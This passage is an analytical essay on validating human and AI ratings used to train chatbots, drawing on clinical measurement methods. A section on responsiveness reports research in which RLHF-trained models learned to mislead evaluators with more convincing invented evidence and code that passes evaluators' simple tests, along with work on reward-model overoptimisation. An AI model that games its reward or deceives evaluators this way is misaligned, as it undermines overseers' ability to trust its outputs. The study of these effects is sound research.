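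Sachdeva and colleagues nevertheless recommend that, where necessary, developers train white raters to match the sensitivity of minority raters, who have experience that the majority lacks. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity*, similarly argue that raters who identify with the people a comment discusses give more nuanced ratings than random raters. The recommendation may well be right, but the statistics don't establish it. Sachdeva and colleagues also found that white raters were more sensitive to comments about white people, but they don't suggest that everyone else should match white raters on those comments. The reason for treating the two cases differently comes from knowing who suffers from hate speech.

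### Nine AI models on a human scale

Developers who use AI judges also need to know whether an instrument works the same way for AI judges as for people. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate comments on the same ten hate speech items. They fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated how severe each model was on that scale.

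All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they were more likely to rate a comment as hateful. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to below −1 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with a rater whose severity is 0, GPT-5.4 had 1.2 times the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent options, and Llama had more than 2.7 times the odds. Among a wider set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe, and so closer to the human median (correlation 0.52). Averaging the nine models' ratings would not remove the difference from human raters, because all nine differ in the same direction.

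#### Literal readings of an item

The models' general severity did not fully explain their ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and item, 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, and they generally rated comments as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide less readily than it predicted.

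For example, one comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. 65% of human raters considered it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Humans and models gave similar answers about whether a comment about disabled people was violent, but 75% of the humans also called it genocidal, compared with one model in nine. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe items more literally. The genocide item asks whether a comment calls for the deliberate killing of a large group of people, so a literal reader may be following the instructions better than the human raters did. Comparing models with the human scale shows where they differ from people, but not whether the people or the models understood the item as its developer intended.

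The scale the researchers built from the models' ratings alone ranked the comments much as the human scale did (correlation 0.92). The positions of the items differed more, with dehumanisation, violence and genocide further from the other items on the models' scale. A developer who checked only the ranking of comments would have missed this difference. A Rasch model assumes that every item has the same loading, so these item terms can detect uniform DIF but are poorly suited to finding non-uniform DIF.

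#### Agreement on options that don't work

The models often gave similar ratings while using the response options badly. On a scale that works, it should take a more hateful comment to move a rating from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree". The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement statistic, for five of the ten items.

| Item | Agreement among humans | Agreement among models | Models' thresholds in order |
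|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.78 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Humiliation | 0.64 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Dehumanisation | 0.55 | 0.72 | No |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | No |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | No |

Raters can agree closely and still have disordered thresholds. If all nine models switch from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at about the same point, they will agree well, but the options in between will carry little information.

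Human raters had this problem too. For the human scale, the researchers had reduced the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide to two options each. They had also merged options for humiliation, an item on which the models used all five options in order. Overall, the models may therefore have used the options no worse than people did, so the result is stronger evidence of a problem with the items than with the models.

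#### Question order and the target of a comment

Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the first eight items, so that genocide came first and sentiment eighth. Most models became more severe, but the change was statistically significant only for the four with the lowest scores on the capability index: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. The odds of choosing the next more hateful option fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. A factor of 1.84 would reduce a 50% chance to 35%. The reversed instructions printed in the paper also leave out an example from the dehumanisation item, so order may not be the only cause.

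When the researchers asked for one item at a time, most models' severity changed by less than 0.2. MiniMax's fell by 0.63, which nearly doubled its odds of choosing a more hateful option. How a developer presents the items can therefore affect one model much more than another.

Finally, the researchers tested whether each model's severity depended on which group a comment targeted. They used up to 5,990 comments about 14 groups and found a statistically significant effect in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The models generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally gave lower hatefulness ratings than predicted, and the less capable ones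 gave higher ratings.

The paper's charts mark results as significant at p < 0.1, which is a loose threshold, but chance alone would produce only about 13 such results out of 126. With so many comments, though, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The raters whose scores served as the standard were also more sensitive to some comments than others. If they had overlooked some hostility towards Muslims, a model that detected it would appear to overrate hatefulness.

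The results come from social media comments in English. Their effect on AI feedback would depend on how developers use the judges. Two replies to the same question usually concern the same group of people, so a model's severity towards that group would largely cancel out when the replies are compared. Severity would still affect which replies are rejected if a developer rejected every reply that scored above a fixed level of harm. An unusually literal reading of an item could affect both the comparisons and the rejections.

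### Depression ratings from 880 AI raters

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, October 2026) shows how much a correction for severity can achieve. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 AI raters. Each rater read 189 interviews and estimated each person's score on the PHQ-8, an eight-item depression questionnaire. The participants had completed the questionnaire themselves, and a score of 10 or more counted as a positive screen.

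The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%. No participant got the same screening result from every rater. One participant with a PHQ-8 score of 5, well below the cutoff, screened positive with half of the raters.

Even raters that were good at ranking people often disagreed about whom to flag. Typical versions of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally likely to score someone with a positive screen above someone without one (81% and 80%). But out of 100 people, the Qwen version would flag 24 and the Mistral version 80. This is mostly a difference in severity, since Mistral gave almost everyone higher scores. Among raters that ranked people correctly at least 70% of the time, two chosen at random disagreed on whether to flag 40% of participants.

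Lin then used 40 participants with known questionnaire scores to reset each rater's cutoff. Average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement came from raters ranking people differently, which moving a cutoff can't change. When every rater had to flag the same number of people, two raters still made different decisions about 18% of them.

Some of the differences came from how the models interpreted the instructions. Telling them to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent changed the task and reduced the share of people flagged by a median of 27 percentage points. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", shifted the share by a median of 21 points, even though it didn't change the task.

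Lin's main results held up in 86 further interviews, but they partly reflect the study's choice of raters. The 880 combinations were deliberately varied, and some ranked people worse than chance. Among the 75 that met stricter standards of accuracy, disagreement was 12%. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so leading commercial models might agree more. No clinicians rated the interviews, so the study can't show whether clinicians would have done better. Lin cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed after watching the same recorded interviews. Psychiatrists responded to such findings by adopting explicit diagnostic criteria and structured interviews.

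### Whether corrections erase minority views

Some critics of standard rating methods would object that disagreement between groups is often the most valuable part of a dataset. If a developer corrects for it as a measurement problem, people in the minority lose their influence over the model.

Correcting for differences between groups of raters can remove real information. Suppose 100 people rate a comment for hatefulness from 0 to 4. Ninety see little wrong and give it 1, while ten recognise a coded insult aimed at their own group and give it 4. The average is 1.3. If those ten rate everything else as other people do, a correction for general severity leaves the average at about 1.3. But if the developer estimates how much higher this group rates comments about itself and subtracts the difference, the average falls to 1.0 and the only evidence of the insult is lost.

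The harm comes from subtracting the difference, not from estimating it. A majority vote would also have ignored the ten raters, and it would have hidden the gap. With a model that has a term for each group, the developer can at least see the gap and then report both groups' scores, give more weight to the people a comment targets, or ask them what they saw. Sachdeva and colleagues, who want minority raters to have more influence, used such a model to find the differences.

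However, this answer is weaker when the disagreement concerns general severity. A rater may score every reply about suicide methods as extremely harmful because she believes a chatbot should never discuss them. If she rates only replies of that kind, a severity correction will treat her belief as a habit and adjust her scores towards everyone else's. To tell the two apart, the developer would have to ask for her reasons or have her rate other kinds of reply.

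Terms for demographic groups can also misrepresent the people in them. Raters within each racial group varied widely in the 2022 study. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites research in which individual rating habits or moral values predicted safety ratings better than demographics did. Collecting that information is expensive, so the paper still describes demographic groups as a useful substitute.

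Small groups' preferences are also hard to estimate in practice. Estimating a group's preference to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 independent comparisons. If the group makes up 2% of raters, a developer who recruits at random would need about 20,000 comparisons to get 400 from that group. Recruiting more people from the group would be cheaper, but the developer has to know beforehand which groups matter.

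Clinical researchers have good reason to remove an item about crying from a depression questionnaire, because they want to compare men and women fairly. AI developers usually want to know what different people think of a response, so they have less reason to make the groups look alike. Removing every question on which groups of raters differ would make the scores easier to compare, but could also remove the questions that show which groups a chatbot serves badly.

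## Whether ratings follow real improvement (responsiveness)

If a chatbot's ratings rise after retraining, the chatbot may have improved, it may have learned to look better than it is, or the raters may have become more generous. Medical researchers test an instrument's responsiveness, which is its ability to detect real change, and these tests could help a developer find out why the ratings rose.

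### Evidence that patients have changed

Responsiveness is the validity of a change in score, so researchers test it much as they test construct validity, by predicting how changes in score will relate to other evidence of change. Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010), in *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, describe a study of two questionnaires for people with irreversible vision loss. The researchers predicted that changes in scores on the two questionnaires would correlate more strongly with changes on another vision questionnaire than with changes in measured eyesight or general health.

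The COSMIN panel rejected two popular ways to assess responsiveness. These are the effect size, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the first scores, and a test of whether the average change is statistically significant. Both measure change in the scores, which can happen without any change in the patients. If everyone in a trial expected the drug to work and reported less fatigue out of optimism, the effect size could be large even though nobody was less tired.

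AI developers often report something like an effect size, such as a new model beating the old one in 60% of comparisons. That win rate shows that raters noticed some difference between the models, but it isn't evidence that their ratings follow real improvement.

Angst (2011) argued in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness* that the COSMIN panel was wrong to reject the traditional methods. When researchers already know that a treatment works, they can get some information about a questionnaire from the effect size. *Responsiveness and minimal important differences for patient reported outcomes* accepts trials of such treatments as a way to test responsiveness. An AI developer could run an equivalent test by asking raters to compare a model with a deliberately weakened copy.

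An instrument meets COSMIN's criterion for responsiveness if the results match the researchers' prediction or if the area under the curve is at least 0.70. The area under the curve is the chance that a patient who really improved has a larger change in score than one who didn't. Many clinical instruments lack this evidence. *Impairment-based assessments for patients with lateral ankle sprain* (Schurz, Wagemans and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 49 studies and found little on responsiveness. *Measurement properties of patient-reported outcome measures used in rehabilitation of adults* (Köke, Bastiaenen and colleagues, 2023) found no study of responsiveness for the original Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale in people with chronic pain.

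### How patients' judgements set the MID

An instrument can detect a change that is too small for anyone to care about. To estimate the minimal important difference (MID), the smallest change that matters, researchers usually ask patients whether they feel better. Suppose patients fill in a fatigue questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, before treatment and again three months later, when they also say how they have changed overall.

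| Patient's own judgement | Average fall in fatigue score |
|---|---|
| About the same | 1 point |
| A little better | 6 points |
| Much better | 17 points |

One method sets the minimal important difference (MID) at the average change among patients who feel a little better, which here is 6 points. Another sets it at the cutoff that best separates patients who report an important improvement from those who don't. Researchers can use a doctor's judgement of improvement instead of the patient's, but most don't. *How is the minimal clinically important difference established* reviewed 36 studies that used patients' or doctors' judgements, and 30 of them relied on patients alone.

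The size of the minimal important difference (MID) depends on how much change counts as important. *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (de Vet, Terwee and colleagues, 2006) compared studies that accepted a slight improvement with studies that required a moderate or large one. The MID was about one standard error of measurement in the first group and about two and a half in the second. It can also vary with how ill patients were at the start and whether they got better or worse. The FDA's draft guidance on endpoints therefore recommends a range of values. It also warns that patients may judge their change by how they feel now, because they don't remember accurately how they felt before.

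Some researchers have estimated the MID from the spread of scores alone, for example as half a standard deviation. A review of 38 studies found that most MIDs were close to this figure. But the spread depends on who is in the sample. If the standard deviation were 20 points in a varied group and 10 in a more uniform one, the MID would be 10 points in the first group and 5 in the second. A 6-point improvement would then reach the MID only in the second group, even if it felt the same to patients in both. De Vet and colleagues argue that half a standard deviation is closer to the smallest change people can detect than to the smallest they consider important. In its draft, the FDA accepts such figures as information about measurement error, but not as the sole basis for an MID, because they aren't based directly on patients' views.

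The Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire is an example of a measure with an established MID. It has 23 questions about living with heart failure and gives an overall score from 0 to 100. According to *Reliability of a German version of the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire*, a difference of 5 points is clinically important. *The Relationship Between the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire and Electrocardiographic Parameters* describes gains of 5, 10 and 22 points, and losses of 5, 17 and 25 points, as small, moderate and large.

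Researchers can then check whether the instrument is precise enough to detect the minimal important difference (MID). If the smallest detectable change for one patient is 15 points and the MID is 5, a 5-point change in one patient could easily be random error. Averaging across a group reduces this error. *The Otitis Media-6 questionnaire*, a study of a questionnaire about children's ear infections, calculates the number of patients needed as (smallest detectable change / MID)², which is nine in this example.

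### What a win rate means

In AI training, the model changes, and raters judge its responses before and after. Developers often summarise the result as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the new model. They can convert a win rate into a difference in reward with the Bradley-Terry formula, or into Elo points, a scale from chess. A 400-point Elo lead means odds of ten to one that raters prefer the leading model.

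The table also shows how many independent comparisons a developer needs for an 80% chance of distinguishing each win rate from 50% at the 5% significance level. The last two columns assume that a quarter of the answers are random, as might happen if some raters had no preference.

| True win rate | Difference in reward | Elo points | Comparisons needed | Win rate with a quarter of answers random | Comparisons then needed |
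|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 14 | 4,900 | 51.5% | 8,700 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 | 780 | 53.75% | 1,390 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 | 190 | 57.5% | 350 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 147 | 47 | 65% | 85 |

If a quarter of the answers are random, a true 60% appears as 57.5%, and the developer needs nearly 1.8 times as many comparisons. She may need even more, because comparisons by the same rater or about the same request are not independent.

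With about 80,000 comparisons, a developer could usually distinguish a win rate of 50.5% from chance, but few users would notice the difference. AI developers do not seem to have agreed on a win rate that marks a difference users care about, as 5 points does on the heart failure questionnaire.

A developer could use medical researchers' method to estimate the smallest win rate that reflects a difference users consider important. People could use the old version of a chatbot for one week and the new version for another, without knowing which was which, and then say whether the second was about the same, a little better or much better. Repeating this with several pairs of versions would show which win rate usually goes with "a little better". The prices that PRISM-X participants named for each model are a step in this direction, though people who would pay a few cents more for a model may not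 consider the difference important.

A single threshold might still mislead, because very different changes can produce the same win rate. A new model could win 55% of comparisons because it is slightly better at everything, or because it always wins on the tenth of requests that involve medicine and is no different on the rest. Someone who uses the chatbot for medical questions would care much more about the second change.

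### Approval and correctness before and after training

The best test of responsiveness uses tasks with known answers, so researchers can measure improvement without relying on raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on two small open models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked, which they could test on their own cases. Most of the 35 people who judged answers described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, and the 10 who judged programs were students with Python experience. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether a response came from the model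 before or after training.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments or one trained on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks that evaluators tended to write.

| Result | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
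|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False-positive rate (wrong answers approved) | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although it should have stayed roughly level if it measured correctness. Evaluators also became worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. They did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

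The approval and error rates together also suggest which mistakes increased, because approving a wrong answer raises both rates, while rejecting a right one raises the error rate but lowers approval. If correctness did not change, nearly all the extra errors in programming came from approving faulty programs. With the task-specific reward model, about 11 points of the 15.6-percentage-point rise in the error rate came from approving wrong answers and about 5 from rejecting right ones. "Not sure" counted as a rejection, which partly explains how the error rate could exceed 50%.

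The evaluators' comments and the responses themselves suggest how training changed the models. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

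Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for being correct. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the training did nothing to improve the model's explanations, and evaluators often chose "not sure". Since approval had also risen when the models had not improved, it did not reliably follow real improvement.

#### The dispute over the experiment

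In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and reran part of its experiment. They found that the question-answering model had seen only the beginning of each passage during training. For about 86–88% of the questions, that extract did not contain enough information to identify the correct answer. The reward models had not seen the passage at all. Without enough information to learn to answer correctly, a model can raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

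Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the general reward model the full passages, switched to a newer model and made it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They found a milder version of the problem in programming, where the software cut off about a third of the task descriptions.

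Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. They deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long article.

The critique seriously weakens the experiment as evidence of what ordinary training does. A competent developer would try to give the model the information it needs, and accuracy improved a great deal when Chandna and colleagues did so. The critique does less to weaken the evidence about the evaluators, who had the passage and still approved more wrong answers after training. However, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the three minutes they were given was too short for a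 thorough check. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know whether approval would also have risen when accuracy rose to 72%.

They also accept that optimising for feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. They think paid raters' feedback differs importantly from users' feedback, and they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

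### Improvements that raters can't see

A questionnaire has a ceiling effect when many people have the best possible score, so their scores can't improve. If a mobility questionnaire asks about nothing harder than climbing stairs, it can't show that a patient who could already climb them has started running. The study of the ear infection questionnaire used a common criterion of more than 15% of respondents at the highest or lowest score. Mokkink and colleagues note that a large ceiling effect may mean the questionnaire leaves out part of the construct.

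The share of AI responses given the top rating can far exceed 15%. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5 after RLHF, so the scale could hardly register any further improvement. The paper describes this as a 48% increase. Whether that means percentage points or a relative increase, well over 15% of responses already had the top rating before training. Misleading language also became more common after training. For instance, the use of weasel words rose by about 10% on a set of political questions.

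Comparisons avoid this problem because they have no top score, but they also stop registering improvement when raters can't tell which of two good responses is better. Suppose the old model makes a serious mistake in 10% of its answers, the new one does so in only 1%, and the models are otherwise equal. Raters who catch every mistake would prefer the new model 54.5% of the time, because in most pairs neither answer contains a mistake and they choose at random. Raters who catch only a third of the mistakes would prefer it 51.5% of the time, and the developer would then need about 8,700 comparisons to detect the tenfold reduction in serious mistakes.

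As models take on harder tasks, raters will probably catch a smaller share of the models' mistakes. The raters' choices will then depend more on style, and training on those choices will mostly change the models' style.

### Raters' rising standards

People who fall ill may come to judge their lives by different standards, care about different things, or change their idea of what a good life is. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz set out a theory of this "response shift" in 1999. A patient who can no longer walk far might rate her quality of life as highly as before because she now compares herself with others on the ward. Both answers are sincere, but the difference between them doesn't measure how much her condition changed.

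Raters of AI responses may go through something similar. A reply that seemed remarkable a few years ago might seem ordinary to someone who now uses a chatbot every day. Average ratings could then stay level for years while the models improved.

Response shift, a change in the standards people judge by, is much easier to test for in raters than in patients. Researchers can ask patients to rate their earlier health by their current standards, but patients may not remember it accurately. A rater can reread the old reply. Suppose raters gave an older model's replies an average of 80 in 2024 and a new model's replies an average of 82 in 2026. If they rate the old replies again in 2026 and give them an average of 65, the improvement by 2026 standards is 17 points rather than 2.

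Comparing old and new replies side by side removes the effects of a rater's general severity and of a general rise in standards, but not the effect of changes in what raters care about. Raters who used to be impressed by fluent writing but now take it for granted and look for accuracy might prefer a different reply than they would have before. What people say they want from AI may change more slowly than their standards, since most returning PRISM-X participants stood by what they had written two years earlier.

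Expectations can also change the scores. The FDA warns that people may report more improvement late in a trial because they think the patient should be better by then. Similarly, a rater who knows that a reply comes from the newest model could score it higher because they expect it to be better.

### Training against the measure

In a drug trial, the company finalizes the drug before patients fill in the questionnaire. If the questionnaire has a flaw, such as giving too much weight to sleep, a drug that happens to make people sleepy may look better than it is. Training, by contrast, adjusts a chatbot thousands of times to raise its score, which makes any response that scores better than it deserves more likely.

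When a developer selects responses by their scores, even purely random errors make the selected responses look better than they are. Suppose scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 25 and a reliability of 0.60. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of ten responses, its score will be about 88 on average, but its true level will be only about 73, because luck usually raised its score. The selected response is still better than average, but by about 23 points rather than 38.

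Systematic errors can make the result worse than the starting point. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human raters, who would have cost too much, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

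When they picked the best of many responses, the large model's score followed a simple formula:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the responses from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest when d is α / 2β. It falls to zero at twice that distance, and beyond that the responses are worse than they would be with no selection. Larger reward models and more training data allowed larger gains.

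Because this experiment used a model in place of human raters, it could only show what happens when a reward model departs from its raters. Wen and colleagues studied what happens when the raters themselves are wrong. They point out that people can usually see when a model has exploited a faulty reward model, for example by writing a barely readable summary, and can reject the result. People are unlikely to reject a response that has fooled them. In the study's programming task, the reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The reward was a good substitute for human judgement by the usual standard, but training on it still made people approve more faulty programs.

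Developers can limit the damage by applying the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model or by stopping training early. Collecting new comparisons as the model changes also helps when the reward model no longer matches what raters prefer, but it can't correct a mistake that the raters share.

For this reason, a developer can't rely on a validity test done before training. The FDA ties an instrument's validity to a context of use, and a trained model's responses are in effect a new population. Training tends to remove the errors that raters notice, so raters who caught 70% of the errors in the old model's answers might catch only half of those in the new one's. The developer would need to measure the share of errors caught again on a fresh sample, with an independent check of which answers are right.

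*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports a small check in which two of its researchers and an AI judge, GPT-5-nano, judged the same 200 pairs of responses. Each pair contained a reference response and one saved at some stage of the model's training. The researchers preferred the trained model's response in 70.0% and 71.5% of pairs, and the AI judge preferred it in 68.5%. Each researcher agreed with the AI judge on about 75% of pairs (kappa 0.45), and the researchers agreed with each other on 78% (kappa 0.53).

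This is reassuring about the overall win rate. But the check combined early and late stages of training, so it could have missed a drop in agreement towards the end, when over-optimisation is most likely. It also compared people's judgements with the AI judge's, so it couldn't detect errors they shared.

#### Hospital payments

Health care most resembles AI training when payments depend on what patients report. Since 2012, Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, has based a small part of its hospital payments on a patient survey. The survey covers patients' experience of care rather than their health, and used to include questions about pain control. Some doctors objected that these questions encouraged hospitals to prescribe opioids. In 2016, the agency that runs Medicare decided to drop the questions from the payment formula, although it said it knew of no studies linking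 the scores to prescribing.

The incentive to raise scores is much weaker for a hospital than in RLHF. Only a small share of a hospital's income depends on the survey, results arrive slowly, and professional duties limit what staff will do for a better score. In RLHF, a language model receives its reward after every batch of responses, and apart from the penalty for moving too far from the original model, the reward determines everything it learns at that stage. Medicare could also remove the pain questions and keep the rest of the survey, which a developer can't do when raters give only one overall choice.

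## What a validated feedback instrument would contain

Public feedback datasets already have some of the evidence expected under clinical standards. The table lists, without grading it, the evidence found for two of them on each of the eight components of the FDA's rationale. One is PRISM, in which Kirk and colleagues had people rate replies on a slider. The other comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. "None found" means only that a search turned up no published evidence, not that the dataset failed.

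| Component | PRISM | Memory dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A. The type of assessment suits the construct | Reasons for having users rate replies to their own messages | Reasons for asking users about their own questions and memories |
| B. The instrument covers the construct | Ratings of separate qualities, and written comments | Optional notes explaining choices |
| C. Administration is appropriate | Instructions and a guide to every variable | Instructions and pictures of the screens |
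| D. People understand the task as intended | None found | None found |
| E. The scoring is appropriate | Reasons for using a slider | A comparison of strong and slight preferences |
| F. Other influences are not too strong | Hidden scores, and replies of about 50 words to limit the effect of length | Attention checks, and instructions that did not favour personalised replies |
| G. Measurement error is not too large | A later reanalysis of repeated ratings by other researchers | 75 hidden repeats |
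| H. Scores correspond to what matters to users | A comparison with priorities that users had stated earlier | None found |

The clearest gap is component D, which a few interviews could fill. Component C matters less for these datasets because the FDA applies it when someone other than the respondent runs the assessment, and here a website showed everyone the same screens. PRISM's evidence for component H is mixed. Participants' reasons for choosing a reply matched their ratings of how well it performed, except on safety, but bore little relation to the priorities they had stated in an earlier survey.

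Many preference datasets record less than these two. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), outsiders can usually see the prompts, responses and choices, and often the times, but rater identifiers aren't reliably available. Outsiders rarely learn how long a rater had been working or what she had read earlier that day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that weeks of distressing material could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, which averaging would not correct. This remains a hypothesis that can't be tested without records of raters' identities, working time and earlier reading, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than comparisons of replies.

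### Questions for the person who asked

Suppose a developer wants to measure how well a reply helped the person who asked for it. The FDA advises companies to look for an existing instrument first. If none fits, the developer starts by defining the construct, which might be how far the reply moved the person towards doing or deciding what they had asked about.

The context of use could cover adults who ask a chatbot for practical advice in English and answer the instrument's questions just after reading the reply. The developer would use the scores to compare versions of the chatbot and to train it. This context excludes fiction, companionship and anything that software can check, so a high score would not be evidence that the chatbot is a good companion.

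The developer then interviews 20 to 30 users about replies that did and didn't help them, and stops when several interviews in a row add nothing new. Some of this material already exists in PRISM, whose participants wrote about 29 words after each conversation on what was good, what was missing and what an ideal exchange would have looked like.

A first draft might contain these five items:

| Item | Response options |
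|---|---|
| 1. How much of what you asked did the reply deal with? | None of it / some of it / most of it / all of it |
| 2. How easy was it to tell what the reply recommended? | I couldn't tell / I had to reread it / it was clear the first time |
| 3. How much more did you need to find out before you could act or decide? | Almost everything / several things / one thing / nothing |
| 4. Did you find anything false in the reply? | Yes, and it could have caused harm / yes, but it was minor / no, and I checked |
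| 5. How did the tone affect how easily you could use the advice? | It made it harder / it made no difference / it made it easier |

Every item also has a "cannot judge" option. On item 4, this is the right answer for anyone who didn't check, since a reader who noticed no errors may not have looked for any.

"Cannot judge" should count as a missing answer, not a middle score. The FDA expects scoring rules to state how many answers a score requires and how to treat missing ones. Its example is a patient who has little difficulty walking across a bedroom and skips the question about jogging. Filling the gap with the average of her other answers would overstate her mobility. Similarly, if a user finds a reply clear but can't judge its accuracy, the clarity rating should not be used to fill in an accuracy rating.

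### A scoring rule with a cap

Helpfulness is probably a composite, so the developer has to choose how to combine the items. Suppose five items are each scored from 0 to 10. Reply A gets 10 on every item except accuracy, where it gets 0 because its error could have caused harm. Reply B gets 7 on every item. A simple average gives A 8 and B 7. Few users would want A to score higher, so the rule could cap the overall score at 2 for any reply with a harmful error.

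People often combine criteria in ways that a weighted sum can't express. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, cite a study of kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Kitch and Shah's method for learning such rules assumes only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the total. It penalises departures from a weighted sum and uses held-out data to set the size of the penalty.

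On hotel ratings, this method reduced the avoidable part of the prediction error by up to 69% compared with a weighted sum, although the gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. A developer could therefore start with a weighted sum and a cap, also ask some users for an overall verdict, and change the rule if its predictions of those verdicts were poor.

### Results that would force a revision

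The next table lists the tests in order. The cutoffs for misreadings, top scores and reliability follow clinical practice, and the others are suggestions.

| Step | What the developer does | Result that would force a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Content interviews | Asks users what counted as help | Users describe a kind of help that no item covers |
| Cognitive interviews | Asks 20 people what each item means | More than one person misreads the same item |
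| Pilot | Tries the items on 400 users | More than 20% answer "cannot judge" on an item, or more than 15% give the top total score |
| Linking responses | Has every rater score a few of the same prepared replies | A reply's level moves by more than two standard errors between rounds |
| Hidden repeats | Shows raters some replies a second time | Reliability is below 0.70 |
| DIF tests | Compares at least 200 raters from each group | A difference on one item changes which version of the chatbot scores higher |
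| Delayed outcome | Asks users two weeks later what happened | Early scores do not predict later benefit |
| MID study | Finds the smallest difference in score that matters to users | The planned sample is too small to detect that difference |

The pilot should come before the first training contract. The minimum of 200 people per group comes from the COSMIN criteria that Swan and colleagues summarise.

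Linking responses need special preparation because each user asks a different question, so their ratings don't overlap. Every user could also rate the same three prepared replies to invented questions. The hate speech corpus is a possible model. Sachdeva and Boudol report that 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 ratings, support its whole scale. The invented questions should concern things that rarely change, since a linking response about tax rates, for example, would soon be out of date.

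The FDA wants the gap between test and retest to be long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough for their health to stay stable, and mentions one to two weeks as an example of a stable period. Hidden repeats have a similar problem. A reply doesn't change, but after a week or two its reader may have followed the advice and found that it didn't work, so her second rating would reflect hindsight as well as random error. Repeats at that interval should therefore use the linking responses, whose advice she never needed.

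The delayed outcome should capture the user's judgment in hindsight. Each user in this study sees only one reply, because she couldn't say later which of two had helped. Suppose users score the reply out of 100 when they receive it, then say two weeks later how much it helped. Those who say it made no difference had given it 55 on average, those it helped a little had given it 63, and those it helped a lot had given it 78. One estimate of the MID is then 8 points, the difference between the first two groups. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25, the developer needs about 150 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

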